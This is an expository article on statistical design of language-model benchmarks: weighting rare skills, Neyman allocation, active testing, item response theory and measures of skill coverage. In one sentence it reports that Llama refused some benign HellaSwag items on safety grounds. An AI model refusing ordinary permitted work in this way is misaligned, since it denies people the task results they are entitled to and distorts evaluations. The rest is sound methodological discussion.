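The median word in the extreme tail is about 160 times rarer than the median word in the head, yet average accuracy fell by less than three points under every method. The models assigned much lower probabilities to the rarer sentences, but they did so for both sentences in a pair, and the correct one usually still had the higher probability.

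These averages cover 67 types of pair with very different results. On one type of passive sentence, yes/no accuracy fell from 91% in the head to 76% in the extreme tail. Rejecting "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that *flounce* doesn't normally take an object, which a model can learn only from examples of the word. Where word endings show the answer, as in subject-verb agreement, accuracy mostly held up or rose. White and Arase suggest that rare words remove some misleading cues. In their example "The man bags", a model may take the verb *bags* for a noun because the word is so common as one.

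Some of these trends changed completely with the answer format. For pairs that test whether a verb can go without its object, accuracy based on sentence probability barely moved with rarer words, from 66.6% to 65.0%, while yes/no accuracy dropped from 87.0% to 72.6%. A tester with only the sentence-probability figures might conclude that rare words made no difference, although the models were already doing poorly by that method. Gemma-4-31B showed the opposite pattern on one type of ellipsis, where words are left out and understood. It fell from 60.9% to 37.5% by sentence probability but stayed at about 92% on the yes/no question. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which its developers did train to follow instructions, even the overall trend changed direction, with accuracy on rarer words rising from 75.3% to 77.1% under one method and falling from 87.2% to 82.7% under the other.

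The grammar was held fixed, but rare words break into more tokens, so the average sentence grew from 9.7 tokens in the head to 14.0 in the extreme tail. When White and Arase matched pairs for length, the decline by sentence probability got slightly larger, so length doesn't explain the decline. Some of the rare sentences were poor test items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the types. For the eight types chosen because models did worse on rare words, the speakers couldn't decide on 16% of head pairs and 33% of extreme-tail pairs, often because they didn't know the words. Keeping only the pairs on which at least two speakers agreed with the answer key reduced the models' decline on those types from 6.7 points to 4.2.

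Rare words were also in short supply for some contrasts, which work only with a small set of verbs or adjectives. White and Arase used the nearest words available, so for a few types none of the critical words on the acceptable side fell within the extreme-tail range. The word frequencies come from general word counts, not the models' training data, so the bands only approximate training frequency, though the falling sentence probabilities suggest that the approximation is reasonable.

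### When one skill becomes ten

The most serious objection to equal weights is that "equal" depends on how the tester divides up the skills. For example, a test might cover ten skills, including multiplication. Model A has mastered multiplication and four others, and Model B has mastered six skills but not multiplication, so B leads by 60% to 50%. If the tester replaces multiplication with ten separate skills, one for each times table from 1 to 10, the list grows to 19. A has then mastered 14 skills and B still has six, so A leads by 74% to 32%, although neither model has changed.

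In general, if a tester splits one of K skills into m parts and the model has the same accuracy a on each part, the equal-weight score S changes by

(m − 1)(a − S) / (K + m − 1).

Splitting a skill moves the score towards the model's accuracy on that skill. If the model is about equally accurate on every skill, splitting hardly changes the score. Frequency-weighted scores don't have this problem, as the merged esoteric languages showed.

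One reply is that, by the same formula, a single split matters little on a long list. With 1,000 skills, splitting one into ten changes the score by less than one point. But splits that follow a pattern can add up. A test designer who knows mathematics well may list fifty mathematical skills and only one called "law", and those splits all push the score in the same direction.

Another reply is to count two skills as separate only if models can have one without the other. The 120 permutations come close to this ideal because the task itself determines the list. But which skills are separate can depend on the model and the prompt, as it did with the shift ciphers, so a list made for older models may be too fine or too coarse for newer ones.

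A tester could also weight broad groups equally first and then the skills within each group. That stops a finely divided group from dominating, but the choice of groups then matters in the same way. White and Arase's 67 types of pair belong to 13 broader grammatical phenomena. Agreement between determiners and nouns, as in *this book*, has eight types, while agreement between reflexive pronouns and the words they refer to has two. When the 67 types count equally, the seven models that had not been trained to follow instructions lose 1.5 points by sentence probability between the head and the extreme tail. When the 13 phenomena count equally, they lose 1.9 points. Under the yes/no method, with one model left out, the loss is 2.8 points by type and 2.7 by phenomenon.

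In that case both lists support the same conclusion, which anyone can check because White and Arase published the result for every type. Publishing results for each skill is probably the best answer to the objection, since readers who dislike the list can merge its entries or weight them differently. They can't divide an entry more finely than the published results allow, which is a reason to start with a fairly fine list. Settling the list before testing any model also helps, because otherwise a developer could raise a model's score by splitting skills it already has into more entries.

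## The case for extra items on rare or uncertain skills

An equal-weight test has as many items on addition as on tax law, even if every recent model has answered every addition item correctly. Some testers consider most of those addition items wasted and would replace them with items on skills where the result is hard to predict, or where overlooking a failure would do serious harm.

When a model answers an item correctly with probability p, the result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if p is 50% and about 0.01 if p is 99%. At 99% the answer is almost always right, so one more item barely changes the estimate of p.

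A tester can act on this by fixing weights in advance that favour rare skills, on the assumption that models mostly fail at those. Alternatively, the tester can add items wherever the model's answers have varied or a cheaper model's answers suggest errors. These approaches don't always favour the same skills. For example, fixed weights may favour a rare skill even when the model fails at it so reliably that the result of another item is predictable.

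### Fixed weights for rare facts

*From Data to Knowledge* examines how often a fact has to appear in training before a model can recall it. It compares eight models trained on the same set of about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using four designs in two sizes (roughly 200 and 400 million parameters). It tests them on BEAR, a set of facts such as the capital of Uganda. BEAR turns each candidate answer into a sentence, and a model is correct if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. The paper estimates a fact's training frequency by counting the Wikipedia sentences that mention both of its parts, here Uganda and Kampala.

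They sorted the facts into frequency bands and gave band i the weight

w_i = exp(−0.05 × l_i),

where l_i is the lowest frequency in the band. The score is the average of the bands' accuracies under these weights. A band that starts at one occurrence has a weight of 0.95, one that starts at 64 has 0.04, and one that starts at 1,024 has practically none. The weight halves about every 14 occurrences. Facts with no matching sentence get a weight of zero, so the score ignores the rarest facts of all.

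The weights hardly changed the ranking of the models. The medium-sized Llama model came first on both measures, with 34.4% plain accuracy and 27.9% weighted. Further down, two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, each by a tenth of a point. On a larger set of facts, the weighted and plain scores never differed by more than 0.3 points. One reason is that the tests contained few frequent facts. The averages imply that only about 3% of the facts in BEAR occurred 1,024 times or more.

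Every medium-sized model beat the small model of the same design on facts below that threshold, by 2.4 to 3.7 points. Above it, two of the four did worse than their small counterparts. The researchers conclude that models differ mostly on rare facts. In percentage points, however, the eight models' scores varied more on frequent facts (79.4% to 88.7%) than on rare ones (26.2% to 32.7%). Larger models did better more consistently on rare facts, and some of the spread on frequent facts may be noise because there were so few of them.

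The weights were more useful for comparing tests with different mixes of facts. The researchers drew two sets of 1,000 facts from BEAR. In one, 80% of the facts occurred fewer than eight times, and in the other, 80% occurred eight or more times. Plain accuracy differed a lot between the sets, while the weighted score differed less.

A third measure differed least. It assumes that a model recalls a fact with x occurrences with probability

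1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

and summarises each model by its α, which is higher if the model needs fewer occurrences. The medium Llama has an α of 0.120 and the small GPT-2 has 0.084, so at ten occurrences the formula gives them 34% and 28%. It seems to fit frequent facts badly. At 1,024 occurrences it gives the medium Llama 62%, but that model got 85% of the facts at or above that frequency right.

This method requires access to the training text, and counting sentences is a rough way to find facts. Each weight also applies to a whole band, and the researchers point out that a band with only a few facts can therefore have a large and unreliable influence on the score. A tester who plans to weight rare skills heavily should therefore include more items for them.

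### Neyman allocation

A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the number of items for each group. Suppose group h has weight W_h in the average that the tester wants to estimate, its item results have standard deviation σ_h, and it gets n_h items. If the tester weights each group's observed accuracy by W_h and adds them up, the estimate has a variance of

Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h.

For a fixed total number of items, the variance of the estimated overall score is smallest when the number of items in each group, n_h, is proportional to W_h σ_h, where W_h is the group's weight in the overall score and σ_h is the standard deviation of its item scores. If items are scored right or wrong, σ_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's accuracy. It is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.22 at either 5% or 95%.

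A model might be 95% accurate on the 100 most frequent of the 1,000 skills described earlier, 50% accurate on the next 400 and 5% accurate on the last 500. Neyman allocation then depends on which average the tester wants to estimate.

| Skills, by rank | Accuracy | Weight in frequency-weighted mean | Share of items for that mean | Weight in equal-weight mean | Share of items for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
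| 1 to 100 | 95% | 69% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| 101 to 500 | 50% | 21% | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 5% | 9% | 7% | 50% | 33% |

Neyman allocation gives the last 500 skills 7% of the items if the target is the frequency-weighted mean, compared with 9% on a plain frequency-weighted test. If the target is the equal-weight mean, it gives them 33%, compared with 50% on a plain equal-weight test. Their share falls in both cases because the model fails on them so predictably that the rule moves items to the middle group. Someone who adopts Neyman allocation to learn more about rare skills may therefore end up testing them less.

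Neyman allocation works well for estimating the frequency-weighted mean. About 440 items allocated this way give the same precision as 1,000 drawn at random. Most of that reduction comes from fixing each group's share of the items, since shares equal to the groups' weights would require about 510. But with 1,000 items under Neyman allocation, the last 500 skills get 72 between them, so at least 428 go untested. If the model's accuracy on this group of 500 doubled to 10%, the frequency-weighted score would rise by half a point, which is less than its standard error of 0.9 points.

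A tester can also weight skills by how serious their failures are. If a failure on one of the last 500 skills is ten times as serious as any other failure, those skills' share of items rises from 7% to 44%. If the 5% is a guess rather than a measurement, a cautious tester could set the standard deviation for those skills to 0.5, the largest possible value. The skills would then get 15% of the items for the frequency-weighted mean or 53% for the equal-weight mean.

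Test designers usually estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, a small first round of items, but these estimates can be wrong. Suppose the pilot has ten items from the last group. At 5% accuracy, the model gets all ten wrong about 60% of the time. When that happens, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the rule gives the group no further items.

Researchers who run experiments on people have the same problem when they use a pilot to decide how many participants to assign to treatment and control. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that this can give less precise estimates than an even split, particularly when outcomes vary about equally in the two groups, so an uneven split has little to offer, or when extreme outcomes are relatively common. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss of precision to relying on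 a standard deviation from the pilot that is far too small by chance.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses items one by one, unlike Neyman allocation, which treats all items in a group alike. It is useful when there is a large pool of questions but the tester can get answer keys for only a few, perhaps because an expert has to write each one. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model, called the surrogate, to predict where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and draw those items more often.

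Without a correction, this would make the tested model look worse than it is, because the chosen items would be harder than average. So an item with twice the usual chance of selection counts about half as much. More exactly, if the tester draws M items from a pool of N, the m-th result gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the item had of being the m-th choice. There are N − m + 1 items left at that point, so in a purely random draw q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. These weights remove the bias whatever the surrogate predicts, as long as every remaining item has some chance of selection.

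With a perfect surrogate, one test item would be enough to measure a model's error rate. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and the surrogate correctly identifies all 100. The tester can then draw only from those items, each with ten times its usual chance of selection. Whichever item is drawn will show an error, and weighting that error by one tenth to offset the oversampling gives the correct error rate of 10%.

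Real surrogates are much less informative. Suppose a surrogate can distinguish the three groups of skills in the table but not the items within them. Kossen and colleagues' rule draws items in proportion to their expected error. It would give the last 500 skills 38% of the items for the frequency-weighted mean and 70% for the equal-weight mean, far more than Neyman allocation gives them. However, the estimate would be no more precise than one from random draws. With an error rate R and right-or-wrong scoring, the variance per item is R(1 − R) either way (if the tester draws with replacement). So under this rule, a surrogate can reduce the number of items needed only if it provides some information about individual items, beyond which skills are hard.

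Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new answer. Their surrogate gets up to 50 worked examples in its prompt and then stays fixed. They mainly tested the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, now an old model, on text classification. On four tasks, with up to 400 answers, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with randomly chosen items.

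One severe failure occurred on film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. The larger Llama with worked examples served as its own surrogate, and after 400 answers the squared error was more than three times that of random selection. The cause was mislabeled items. Of the 136 items on which the model's loss was highest, 67% had the wrong label, and the failure disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed those items. Presumably the surrogate predicted a correct answer on them, so they were unlikely to be selected but had a large weight if they were. In another task, the smaller Llama's predictions had almost no correlation with the larger one's actual losses, and active testing did about as well as random selection.

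Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that when models write out an answer instead of choosing a label, two versions of the weighting method failed to beat random selection on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate has low uncertainty about an item that the tested model does poorly on, that item is rarely selected, but it can dominate the estimate when it is.

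Liu and colleagues use groups instead. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and they measure how much the ten answers differ in meaning. All questions with ten matching answers form one group, and the rest form four groups by degree of disagreement. The average share of answers that agree with the most common one stands in for the group's accuracy p. A group of N_h questions then gets items in proportion to

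N_h × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).

Items are chosen at random within each group, and each group's result is weighted by the group's size, so the estimate is unbiased even if the smaller model is always wrong.

The 0.75 keeps predictable groups from losing nearly all their items. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as another, apart from rounding. In the table, this would raise the last group's share from 33% to 45% for the equal-weight mean and from 7% to 9% for the frequency-weighted mean. It brings the allocation much closer to the groups' weights, and it didn't reduce precision much in Liu and colleagues' tests.

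They report that their method needs 15% to 28% fewer answers than random selection for the same precision, with an average of 22.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 answers instead of 30. In a comparison on another benchmark, the approximate rule's squared error averaged 84% of the error from random selection. The figure was 91% when each group's share matched its size, and 83% under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, which no tester would know in advance. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the approximate rule beat Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations by five points at one budget.

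### Item response theory and Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues report much larger savings with Fluid Benchmarking, which estimates a model's ability instead of its average accuracy. They use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The theory places test-takers and items on one scale to account for the fact that a student who solves three hard problems has shown more ability than one who solves three easy ones.

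Each model i has an ability θ_i. Each item j has a difficulty b_j, and a discrimination a_j that says how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a strong model keeps failing an easy item, that is a sign that the item has low discrimination, meaning it separates strong models from weak ones poorly, and often that its answer key is wrong.

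To estimate the difficulties and discriminations, Hofmann and colleagues used the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks, with a separate scale for each benchmark. A new model starts with the same first item as every other model. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the unused item with the most information about it,

a_j² p(1 − p).

This measure again includes the variance of a right-or-wrong result, so it favours items the model has an even chance of getting right. At equal discrimination, about five items with a 95% chance of success provide as much information as one with a 50% chance. The model therefore gets harder items as it improves during training.

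Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six other models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each saved during training. They checked how well a version's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. They also measured how much the results varied from one version to the next.

| Method | Average error in rank | Fluctuation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random items, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
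| 50 random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| 50 selected items, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Whole benchmark, accuracy | 9.1 | 23.8 |

Fifty selected items did better than the whole benchmark on both measures. Most of the improvement in rank came from estimating ability, which works even with random items, while the steadier results came mainly from selection. With 500 items, selection reduced the rank error by only 0.1. The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. For one model it rose from about 20 early on to more than 80 halfway through, so a fixed number would have been too large at some points or too small at others.

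The method also avoids the wrong answer keys that spoiled active testing on film reviews. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for a selected set of 100. Results from the 102 earlier models had already shown that the mislabelled items separate good models from bad ones poorly.

None of this measures separate skills. Fluid Benchmarking gives one number per benchmark, and a 50-item test skips at least seven of MMLU's 57 subjects. That may be fine for monitoring a training run, but not for assessing one particular skill.

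### Blind spots in the models used for calibration

One objection to adaptive selection is that it uses earlier models' results to predict which items will be informative, so it can miss skills on which a new model differs from all of them. Suppose all 102 earlier models could do long division and a new model can't. Once the new model's estimated ability is high, the formula gives it a 98% chance of answering each long-division item correctly. If discrimination is equal, each of these items provides about a thirteenth as much information as an item with a 50% chance, so the software is unlikely to choose any of them and detect the gap. It is also unlikely to detect a rare skill that a new model has learned but all the earlier ones lacked.

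Hofmann and colleagues saw something similar when they first tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks. One of their models, Amber-6.7B, got worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, during training, but its estimated ability on that test went up. On most other benchmarks, models improve with training, and the scale favoured the TruthfulQA items that followed this trend. Using a separate scale for each benchmark solved this case, but a skill within a benchmark can go against the benchmark's overall trend in the same way. Allowing two to five abilities per benchmark did not consistently improve the fit.

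They also acknowledge that the scale is limited at the top, because all items that no earlier model got right receive the same maximum difficulty. Stronger models soon reach those items, and a fixed scale doesn't separate the harder ones from the easier ones. They propose refitting the scale regularly with new models. That helps with difficulty in general, but the data won't include a new model's unusual weaknesses until someone has tested it broadly.

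Another response is to collect some results from the new model first. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, using only earlier models and one, five or ten of each new model's own scores. Adding those few scores helped more than adding more old models did. This suggests that a short, broad first round of testing could correct part of the problem. But the predictions were for whole benchmarks, whose averages can hide a weakness in one skill.

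For active testing, Kossen and colleagues recommend a surrogate that makes different mistakes from the tested model. A model used as its own surrogate always agrees with itself, so it can't flag answers that are confident and wrong. Berrada and colleagues' results on MMLU fit this advice. After 100 answers, the squared error for the larger Llama with worked examples was 10% above that of random selection when the model was its own surrogate, and 17% below when the surrogate was Gemma 3 4B, a less accurate model from another company. But on a set of financial news, the same Llama halved the error as its own surrogate. Models from different companies may also still make the same mistakes if they learned from much the same web text.

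Another argument for active testing, and for Neyman allocation with random choice within groups, is that both stay unbiased when the surrogate is wrong. Fluid Benchmarking lacks this guarantee because errors in its item difficulties directly affect the ability estimate. However, a tester normally runs the test once, and an unbiased estimate is right only on average over many repetitions.

Berrada and colleagues never let an item's chance of selection fall below a tenth of what it would be in a random draw. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes ten that require a skill the tested model lacks, and the surrogate model confidently predicts success on all ten. These items add one percentage point to the true error rate. About nine in ten 100-item tests will include none of them, compared with about a third under random selection. In the remaining tests, usually one of the ten appears, with a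 weight of nearly ten, and adds almost ten points to the estimated error rate.

A higher minimum would catch the skill more often. But the method saves fewer items when a tester reserves more for skills that the surrogate predicts are safe, and if every skill has to keep a useful number of items, the result is close to an equal-weight test again.

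## The case for measuring coverage first

Each design so far starts from something the tester already has, such as usage logs, a list of skills or a pool of questions. A skill missing from that source can't affect the score, however the tester sets the weights. Some testers therefore want to know which skills a test covers before deciding how to weight them.

Suppose the tester in the 1,000-skill example can think of only the 500 most frequent skills. The model has mastered 100, so its equal-weight score is 20% instead of the 10% it would get on the full list, and its frequency-weighted score is 76% instead of 69%. The tester couldn't tell from the results that 500 skills were missing, because every skill on the tester's list has test items.

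*Coverage* is the share of relevant skills that a test reaches with at least a stated number of items, m:

coverage = (relevant skills with at least m items) / (all relevant skills).

To calculate the numerator of a coverage ratio, a tester has to know which skills each item calls on. The denominator requires a list of every relevant skill, which is usually much harder to get.

### Labelled skills

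The most direct method is to label each item with the skills it requires, then count the items for each skill. SkillEval, which Arda and colleagues released in October 2026, does this with the 100 skill clusters described earlier. The result is a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill.

If one item counts as coverage, two of the five benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions about format and length), together cover 87 of the 100 skills. Adding the science questions in GPQA brings the total to 98. BBH then adds only one more, although it has more items (5,761) than the other four benchmarks combined. IFEval is the smallest of the five, but it is the only one that covers 13 of the skills.

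Only 64 skills have at least ten items across all five benchmarks combined. This count also depends on the labelling rule. When Arda and colleagues labelled each item with only its main skill, 43 skills had fewer than ten items, and ten of those had none. Allowing several labels per item reduced that 43 to 36 without adding any questions.

SkillEval also estimates how well each model has mastered each skill, using a *cognitive diagnosis model*. Item response theory gives a model one ability, while a cognitive diagnosis model gives it one value per skill. The probability that model i answers item j correctly is

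p = σ( f( α_j (θ_i − d_j) ⊙ q_j ) ).

Here θ_i lists the model's mastery of the 100 skills, d_j lists the item's difficulty on each, and α_j is the item's discrimination. The item's row in the table, q_j, multiplies every skill the item doesn't require by zero. A small neural network f combines the remaining terms so that more mastery never lowers the prediction, and σ turns the result into a probability. A wrong answer to a chemistry item therefore counts directly against only the chemistry skills, and skills such as following word limits are not directly affected.

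These estimates were stable when Arda and colleagues refit the model, and they correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on items left out of the fitting. But they may add little to reporting accuracy on the 38 subtasks into which the five benchmarks already divide their items. When Arda and colleagues controlled for a model's accuracy on each subtask, the average correlation fell to 0.02, measured on the 41 skills with at least ten left-out items. For now, the table of labels seems more useful for measuring coverage than the mastery estimates do for measuring skills.

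One objection to counting labels is that an item can carry a label without testing the skill. An IFEval item in the study has two labels, one for keeping to a word count and one for adapting dialogue into Urdu. Models estimated to have mastered word counts but not Urdu still got it right 97% of the time, so the item counts towards the coverage of Urdu but provides almost no evidence of a model's ability in it. A tester can catch some of these cases by comparing results from models with different skills. On a BBH item about people trading books, models with both of the labelled skills succeeded 74% of the time, and models with only one succeeded 22% to 33% of the time, so both labels seem justified. This check only works if some models have one skill without the other.

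A more serious objection is that Arda and colleagues drew their list of skills from the test items. If one item is enough to cover a skill, the full set covers all 100 skills by construction. The human annotators checked whether an item needed the skill named in its label, but not whether it also needed others. Arda and colleagues do point out that the five benchmarks leave out multilingual reasoning, tool use, long documents, safety and open-ended writing, but they couldn't have learned that from the table.

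The solution is to measure coverage against a list of skills that doesn't depend on the benchmarks. The study had such a list in the Common Core, a set of American school standards with 406 entries for mathematics. It used the Common Core only to compare the two lists, the standards and the benchmark-based one, on how clear, specific and varied they were. It could also have counted the Common Core entries that no benchmark item tests.

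Arda and colleagues also refitted the model without any results from IFEval or MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, which left 14 of IFEval's 62 skills with no data. They then used the refitted model's predictions to choose which of 3,811 language models should answer each IFEval question. The chosen models got 41% right, slightly worse than models picked at random (44%) and far worse than always using the strongest one (73%). Only 23% of IFEval items require any of the 14 skills, so the missing skills can't explain the whole failure. A tester who found that 48 of the 62 skills had data might have expected much better results.

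### Concepts inside a model

A tester can look at what happens inside a model as it processes the questions, instead of labelling them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) does this with *sparse autoencoders*. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Because it uses only a few patterns at a time, each one tends to be active on text about something recognisable, such as football news. Another language model then writes a short description of each pattern, or *concept*.

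In their main experiment, Bohacek and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. They gave it ten benchmarks on facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Write s_ci for how strongly concept c is active in item i, averaged over the item's tokens. The coverage of concept c in a benchmark is then

(Σ s_ci over all items) / (the average of this sum over all concepts),

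so a value of 1 means average coverage. For the whole suite, they take the mean over the ten benchmarks, which gives a small benchmark as much influence as a large one.

Most concepts had low coverage, and a few had very high coverage. The most covered concepts included "English Premier League football discussions" and a marker for the start of a new conversation. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were practically absent from all ten benchmarks. They included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and several about an assistant explaining its own limitations. Nine of the ten benchmarks individually missed at least 30% of concepts, though much of that is harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover topics like football.

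The finding that most concepts have low coverage is weaker than it sounds. Coverage averages 1 whatever the benchmarks contain, so if a few concepts score very high, most must score below 1. Bohacek and colleagues also label the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts "underrepresented", so every suite has some. Coverage doesn't measure how many items reach a concept, so a tester can't use it to judge whether there are enough. A suite with ten times as many items in the same proportions would get identical figures.

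The 314 missing concepts are better evidence, because their activity is close to zero in absolute terms. But some may be missing only because Bohacek and colleagues define activity on an item's input text, and a concept like "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" would mostly appear in a model's replies.

In one case, an outside fact supports the method. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, the method identified compilation and computer security as among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench. That benchmark takes its programming problems from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool. A tester could have found this gap by reading the list of projects, but few would have thought to look for it.

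Another objection is that a concept isn't a skill. A question that mentions Befunge in passing could activate a concept for Befunge without requiring a program in it. Bohacek and colleagues agree that an active concept doesn't show competence, and they measure competence separately by averaging a model's scores, with more weight on items where the concept is more active. This helps evaluate the model, but the passing mention still counts toward coverage.

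The results barely changed across 100 runs that each randomly dropped a fifth of the items. Changing the dictionary made more difference. A dictionary of about 16,000 concepts from another model, Gemma 2 2B, produced similar themes but not the same concepts. For instance, the nearest match to "Explaining time requirements and duration" was the broader "Dates and numeric sequences". A count of missing concepts therefore depends on how finely the dictionary divides them, much as an equal-weight score depends on the list of skills.

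### Activated neurons

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage to shorten existing benchmarks. For each token in a model's answer, the method calculates how much each neuron, one of the individual units that make up much of the network, pushed the model towards that token. It counts the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer as activated. It first picks the item that activates the most neurons, then keeps adding whichever item activates the most new ones, until the chosen items together activate 80% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates.

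The number of items this takes varies enormously. With Llama 3.1 8B as the inspected model, it took 2,082 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and 446 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short passage, has 10,042 items, and 125 of them were enough. (For HellaSwag the inspected model was Qwen2.5-7B, for reasons given below.)

Wang, Ying and colleagues compare their 2,082 questions, which cover all 57 MMLU subjects, with two published short versions of MMLU whose questions were selected using item response theory. The 100 questions in tinyBenchmarks come from 46 subjects, and the 96 in metabench come from 37.

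For comparison, 100 questions drawn at random from MMLU, whose 57 subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions, would reach about 41 subjects on average. So tinyBenchmarks does somewhat better than chance and metabench somewhat worse. A random set of 2,082 questions would almost certainly reach all 57 subjects too. The 100 random questions activated 11.5% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates, compared with 11.0% for tinyBenchmarks and 10.6% for metabench. Neither tinyBenchmarks nor metabench was designed to cover subjects or neurons.

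It isn't clear that leaving out subjects made the short tests worse at their purpose, which is to compare models using few questions. Wang, Ying and colleagues ranked 17 models on each short test and on the full MMLU, then measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order. With 96 questions, metabench scored 0.93 even though it covered only 37 subjects, compared with 0.89 for their own method and 0.86 for random selection. But metabench provides no direct evidence about how models perform in the other 20 subjects.

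The choice of inspected model also strongly affects the results. When Wang, Ying and colleagues chose 2,082 MMLU questions using Qwen2.5-7B's neurons instead of Llama's, Kendall's τ fell from 0.985 to 0.888, well below the 0.968 for random questions. The models' scores on the subset differed from their full MMLU scores by an average of 10.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the Llama selection. The researchers say that some of the selected questions were too easy to separate the models. On HellaSwag, the problem was that Llama refused to answer some items on safety grounds, and the neurons involved in a refusal reveal little about what the question tests.

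More generally, measures taken inside a model depend on the model because its concepts and neurons form during training. A model trained on plenty of Befunge may process a Befunge program in a distinctive way, while a model trained on none may process it as stray punctuation. In the second model, a Befunge item could activate much the same neurons as any other string of symbols, so the software would treat it as a repeat and leave it out. A model's internal activity is therefore least likely to separate the skills it lacks, which are the ones a tester most needs to find.

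A tester can reduce this problem by inspecting several models, preferably including one stronger than the model under test. Bohacek and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries suggests that using another model's concepts can work, at least for finding broad themes. But several models may share the same gaps, as surrogates can in active testing.

### Correlations between benchmark scores

Metabench could rank models well with so few subjects because models that do well on one subject usually do well on others. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses such correlations to measure coverage without looking at the questions or inside a model.

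Suppose many models have taken k benchmarks. Calculate the correlation between the scores on each pair, arrange the results in a k-by-k table, and let λ_1 to λ_k be its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation between models along one of k independent directions, and together they add up to k. The *effective dimensionality* is

d = k² / (λ_1² + … + λ_k²).

It is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and k if none are correlated at all. The same number can be written as

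d = k / (1 + (k − 1) c),

where c is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks.

Wang calculated d for three suites, first with all models and then with the half that had the higher average scores.

| Suite | Benchmarks | d, all models | Models in stronger half | d, stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 229 | 2.86 |
| Extended suite | 12 | 2.11 | 148 | 4.80 |
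| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 19 | 4.74 |

In the preprint, Wang concludes that benchmark suites measure only about three to five independent directions of ability. Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random 500 times, each time into six visible and six held-out benchmarks. The leading model changed in 92% of the splits, and an average of 2.83 of the top five models changed per split.

However, d does not count skills. The extended suite's 4.80 comes from an average squared correlation of 0.136, equivalent to correlations of about 0.37. Twelve benchmarks that each tested a completely separate skill would give the same value if stronger models tended to do better on all of them to that degree. Adding more benchmarks with similar correlations would never raise d above about 7.3. Random noise raises d by weakening correlations, which makes a suite look more varied. Keeping only the stronger half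 of the models also weakens correlations, because it removes much of the difference in general strength, so some of the rise from 2.11 to 4.80 would probably occur in any suite.

The three suites also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The extended suite contains all six benchmarks of the first. LiveBench's stronger half has only 19 models, and the estimate of 4.74 for that half lies outside the preprint's 95% interval of 3.10 to 4.60. But a check on three suites with no benchmarks in common gave values between 2.63 and 3.27, so overlap alone doesn't explain the low figures. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks gave 7.12.

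The 92% figure mostly reflects how close the top models were. The top two were only 0.07 standard units apart on the full suite, so any change in the items could be expected to produce a different leader. If the two halves of the suite were unrelated, the leader among 148 models would change in about 99% of splits, and on average 4.8 of the top five would change. In fact, only 2.83 of the top five changed, so the halves agree quite a lot.

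The preprint's theory is harder to defend. It calculates a "blind spot" of 21.2 standard units for the first suite and declares that the suite can't rank any two models closer together than that. But by its own figures, no model lies more than 5.05 units from the average, so no two can be more than 10.1 apart. Applied literally, the rule would leave even the best and worst models unranked. (Part of the excess comes from an angle of 2.10 radians in the calculation, although the preprint's definition of that angle allows at most 1.57.)

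Wang also simulates how often the top two models would change places if hidden skills counted, and gets 38% to 49%. The simulation assumes that hidden skills are independent of the visible ones. If models that do well on visible skills also tend to do well on hidden ones, as they do across most benchmarks, the true rate would be lower. Rare skills may be exceptions to this tendency, but we can't tell from the scores because they include no results on hidden skills.

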